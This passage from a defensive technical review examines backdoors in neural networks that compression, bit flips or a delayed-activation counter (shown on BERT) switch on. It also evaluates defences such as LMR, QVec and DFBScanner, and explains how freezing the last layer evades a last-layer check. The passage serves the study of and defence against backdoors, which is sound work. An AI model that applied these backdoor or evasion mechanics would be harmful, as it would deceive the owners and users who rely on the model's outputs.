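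On the 32-bit CIFAR-10 network, the search found a pattern of size 215.6 for the target label, compared with a median of 282.1. On the 8-bit version, it returned 27.9 for every label. Pandey and Ye explain that quantisation disrupts the gradients that guide the search. Identical sizes for all ten labels suggest that the search was hardly responding to the network, so the result probably reflects a test that did not run properly rather than a better-hidden backdoor in the 8-bit network.

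A defender may be able to avoid the problem by rounding the parameters and storing the rounded values as 32-bit numbers. This keeps the rounding errors but allows the software to compute gradients as usual. The 4-bit experiments used this method, and Neural Cleanse flagged the traffic-sign network again. It missed the CIFAR-10 network, but that network's clean accuracy (CA) had fallen from 90.8% to 52.7%, too low for normal use. Pandey and Ye did not try this method at 8 bits.

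The paper's abstract states that 8-bit quantisation reduced the detection rate of all five tested defences to zero. However, four of them, including STRIP, had already failed at 32 bits. The published procedure gives each defence only clean data, which would leave STRIP with no triggered inputs to detect. The study therefore shows that quantisation can break the fifth defence, Neural Cleanse, but provides little evidence about the others.

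### Repairing a model before or during compression

Two defences from 2024 change the quantisation step. EFRAP adjusts whether each parameter rounds up or down, and LAC corrects the quantised network's internal values so that they stay close to the original's. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR conference, instead repair the original model before the owner compresses it. The method, LMR, has four steps:

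1. Train the network to misclassify a batch of clean images and note which label it still favours. This training weakens normal neurons more than backdoor neurons, so that label is probably the target.
2. Retrain the network to keep the suspected label's score well below the highest score on clean images of other classes.
3. Find the features whose connections to the suspected label changed most during step 2, and disconnect them from the last layer.
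4. Retrain briefly on clean images to restore accuracy on the suspected class.

If $z_k$ is the score for label $k$ and $c$ is the suspected label, the second step adds this penalty for each clean image from another class:

$$\max\left(0,\ z_c - \max_{j \neq c} z_j + 3\right)$$

Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 8 for "cat" and 6 for "truck", the suspected label. The penalty is 6 − 8 + 3, or 1, and training continues until the gap between the two scores is at least 3. If a trigger or a rounding error then adds 2.5 to the score for "truck", the network still classifies the photograph as a cat. The training enforces this gap only on clean images, so it can't guarantee that every trigger's effect will be smaller than the gap.

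The table gives the ASR, then the CA, on CIFAR-10. The researchers applied every defence to the original model, then measured the first two backdoors after 8-bit quantisation and the third after pruning half the parameters. MNP is an earlier repair method that prunes neurons based on the size of their parameters.

| Backdoor | No defence | Fine-pruning | MNP | EFRAP | LAC | LMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
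| Activated by quantisation | 99.7% / 91.6% | 84.0% / 91.0% | 0.7% / 86.3% | 0.6% / 91.5% | 1.1% / 91.7% | 0.5% / 91.2% |
| Activated by quantisation, trained with a clean teacher network | 99.6% / 93.7% | 8.5% / 92.3% | 1.0% / 87.4% | 0.6% / 93.8% | 1.9% / 93.5% | 0.1% / 91.9% |
| Activated by pruning | 99.99% / 81.7% | 83.0% / 83.6% | 4.7% / 81.5% | 99.4% / 90.2% | 99.3% / 90.2% | 1.5% / 84.1% |
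| Nine ordinary backdoors, average | 96.8% / 95.6% | 24.6% / 89.3% | 3.4% / 93.2% | 89.4% / 95.5% | 81.4% / 95.1% | 0.5% / 95.0% |

LMR is hardly better than the two specialised defences against backdoors activated by quantisation, but it also works against ordinary backdoors and those activated by pruning, where the specialised defences mostly fail. Yang, Xu and colleagues write that no earlier defence handles both ordinary backdoors and those that compression activates. MNP comes close in their own results, although its CA on the three compression backdoors was about four points lower than LMR's.

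LMR needs little clean data. The experiments used 1% of either the test images or the training images (the paper describes it both ways), which would be 100 or 500 images for CIFAR-10. For backdoors that compression activates, the main paper reports results only for CIFAR-10 and 8-bit quantisation, and it includes no adaptive attacker.

Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, tested 4-bit quantisation too. Their method, QVec, measures how rounding changes each parameter $W$ and shifts the original in the opposite direction before the owner quantises it again:

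$$W' = W - \alpha\,(Q(W) - W)$$

In the rounding example, rounding raises 0.16 by 0.04. With $\alpha = 0.5$, QVec first lowers it to 0.14, which then rounds down to 0.1. The triggered image now gives the target label a score of only 0.4, and the clean image still gives it 0.6.

The next table shows the ASR and CA for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 under two attacks that rely on quantisation. The first comes from research on language models, and the second is an earlier attack called Qu-ANTI-zation.

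| Attack and precision | No defence | EFRAP | LAC | QVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model attack, 8 bits | 97.3% / 93.6% | 0.5% / 92.3% | 0.5% / 92.3% | 0.1% / 90.6% |
| Qu-ANTI-zation, 8 bits | 96.7% / 86.4% | 1.3% / 88.3% | 1.3% / 88.2% | 5.2% / 89.0% |
| Language-model attack, 4 bits | 97.3% / 92.9% | 5.4% / 88.8% | 5.4% / 89.0% | 9.3% / 87.5% |
| Qu-ANTI-zation, 4 bits | 97.9% / 67.9% | 1.5% / 85.1% | 1.3% / 85.5% | 11.1% / 79.6% |

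These results don't support the researchers' claim that QVec consistently brings the ASR close to zero. QVec did better than the others in some tests. For example, with MobileNetV2 on Tiny ImageNet at 4 bits, it reduced the ASR of the language-model attack to 12.9%, while EFRAP and LAC left it above 36%.

A real defender might also get worse results from QVec than the researchers did. The published algorithm tries several values of $\alpha$, keeps those that preserve accuracy, and picks the one with the lowest ASR. Measuring the ASR requires triggered inputs, which, according to the paper, the defender doesn't have.

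### Changes in memory

A device may keep a model's parameters in working memory for months. An attacker who can write to that memory, or cause single bits in it to flip, can add a backdoor without changing the stored file. The attack by Costales and colleagues rewrites parameters in memory. Flipping a single bit can also change a parameter substantially. In the usual 8-bit format, the number 5 is 00000101, and flipping the first bit turns it into −123. If the largest parameter in the layer is 0.7, this changes a parameter from about 0.03 to −0.68.

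*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* presents DFBScanner, a check fast enough to repeat while the device is running. It reads only the last layer, which turns the network's features $f(x)$ into a score $w_i \cdot f(x) + b_i$ for each label $i$. If a trigger changes the features by $\delta$, the target label $t$ beats another label $j$ when

$$(w_t - w_j)\cdot f(x) + (w_t - w_j)\cdot\delta + (b_t - b_j) > 0$$

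When $j$ is the correct label, the first term is normally negative, so the other two have to outweigh it. Training a backdoor therefore tends to enlarge the target label's weights $w_t$, turn them towards $\delta$, or raise its bias $b_t$. DFBScanner looks for these traces:

1. It calculates up to 62 measures for every label, such as the average weight, the length of the weight vector and the bias. Some of them measure how far a label lies from the others.
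2. It averages the measures into one score per label.
3. It compares the pattern of scores with the average pattern for clean models, and flags the model if the two are too dissimilar.
4. If it flags the model, it names the label with the highest score as the likely target.

For example, if one label's weight vector has length 1.5 and the other nine vectors have length 1, the mean length is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.15. The unusual label's vector length is three standard deviations above the mean.

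In a test with 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, DFBScanner detected 97.17% of the backdoors and raised false alarms on 0.95% of the clean models. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, it detected 97.22% of the backdoors but raised false alarms on 4.19% of the clean models. The paper's abstract includes only the lower false alarm rate. Checking one model took about 1 millisecond on a desktop processor and 4.84 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 5. Repeating the check on unchanged parameters gives the same answer, so frequent checks don't produce extra false alarms.

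DFBScanner detected backdoors less reliably in some network designs. On CIFAR-10, it caught every backdoor in ResNet-18 but only 66% of those in a network with six convolutional layers. That network was the smallest in the test and probably the closest to what a microcontroller could run.

The check needs no images, but the researchers used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose its measures and thresholds. Without this preparation, it still found nearly all the backdoors when they used it to look for outliers in a collection of mostly clean models. An owner with a single model has no such collection, so the vendor or a model-sharing site would have to supply these measures and thresholds.

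The researchers tested DFBScanner against two bit-flip attacks, which change a model in memory, on 8-bit networks. It caught all 40 altered models and flagged none of the 20 clean ones. Most known attacks of this type change the last layer because that takes the fewest flips, which favours a check that reads only this layer.

A last-layer check cannot directly detect changes in earlier layers. When an attacker took the last layer from a clean model, froze it and trained the backdoor into the rest of the network, detection fell to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. This method also lowered clean accuracy by two to three points and the attack success rate by eight to nine. The check also can't detect an extra path added elsewhere in the network or tampering with the program that runs the model. The experiments did not include backdoors that compression activates, and a model with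 such a backdoor might pass the check before it is compressed.

### Backdoors that wait

Most tests rely on a trigger working the first time the model receives it. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a small module to a language model to delay the backdoor. The module counts triggered inputs and suppresses the trigger's effect until the count reaches a threshold, which was 500 in the main experiments. After that, the model gives triggered inputs the attacker's target label. A defender who happened to try the right trigger a few times before installing the model would see nothing unusual.

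The researchers tested the attack on BERT, a language model from 2018, using four collections of short texts. The attack had almost no effect with fewer than 500 triggers, but with more than that, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 98.7% and 100%. On a collection of hateful and offensive posts, four defences, including STRIP, lowered the ASR after activation from 99.2% to between 96.9% and 97.9%.

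However, the defences also did little against two ordinary backdoors in the same experiment, reducing the attack success rate by at most 6.5 percentage points, so this result doesn't show that the delay defeated them. The published settings are also inconsistent, because under the paper's formula they would activate the backdoor after 22 triggered inputs, not 500.

The evidence applies only partly to device classifiers. An ordinary image classifier has no memory of earlier inputs, so changing its parameters alone can't make it count them. An attacker would have to add a component that stores a value between inputs, or alter the program around the model. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a careful manual inspection may find their module. Some networks that process continuous sound or sensor readings already store values between inputs, so an added counter would be harder to recognise in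 them.

In the published design, the count normally resets when the device reloads the model, so regular restarts could keep the backdoor inactive unless the attacker saves the count elsewhere. An owner can also replay a long recording of ordinary inputs and then repeat the first few hundred. A classifier without memory should give the same answers both times. This test can reveal a delayed backdoor only if the recording contains enough triggers to activate it and the repeated inputs also contain some, which is more likely for triggers that are common in everyday data.

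Once a delayed backdoor is active, its effect is immediate, as with an ordinary backdoor, so tests that check each input during use may still catch it.

### What hashes and signatures establish

A cryptographic hash is a checksum that changes if even one bit of the file does. If the owner records the hash of the model they tested, the device can confirm that it received the same file. But an attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash can defeat this check. A digital signature prevents that. The vendor signs the hash with a private key and the device verifies the signature with the matching public key, so an attacker would need the private key to sign a different file.

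A valid signature shows who approved the model file and that nobody has changed it since. If the file already contained a backdoor or a counter when the vendor signed it, the signature is still valid. An attacker can also reinstall an old, validly signed model with a known backdoor, unless the device refuses versions older than the one it has.

Compressing a model creates a new file, which the original's signature doesn't cover. If the owner signs the compressed model without testing it, the new signature will also cover any backdoor that compression activated. Whoever compresses the model should therefore test the result before signing it.

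Devices often check a signature only during installation or startup, so they miss later changes in memory. A device can catch these changes by periodically hashing the parameters in memory and comparing the result with a trusted value. Unlike DFBScanner, this method covers every layer and needs no clean models for comparison, but it works only if the parameters are supposed to stay the same. A device that keeps learning would need a new trusted value after every approved update. An attacker who controls the whole device could also falsify the comparison, so the program that performs it needs protection from the rest of the software.

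### Testing the model that the device runs

Owners should first inspect the original model, since many tests and repairs work best at full precision. They should then test the exact compressed version that will run on the device. Tests that need gradients can run on a server, using a 32-bit copy of the rounded parameters. Owners should set thresholds for runtime input tests using the device's outputs, because rounding can change the network's confidence.

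The owner should also run the clean validation set on the device itself. For 500 small images, this would take about 90 seconds on the 120 MHz chip from the speed tests. The owner should investigate if accuracy drops a lot or many labels change, but matching results don't rule out a backdoor. If the owner has a captured trigger, testing the model with it is more direct.

Every update needs the same tests, even a small one. Suppose the layer in the rounding example also contained a parameter of 0.84. The step would be 0.12, each 0.16 would round down to 0.12, and the target label would score only 0.48 on the triggered image, so the backdoor would stay inactive. If an update lowered that parameter to 0.7, the step would shrink to 0.1 and the trigger would work, even though the update changed none of the parameters the trigger uses.
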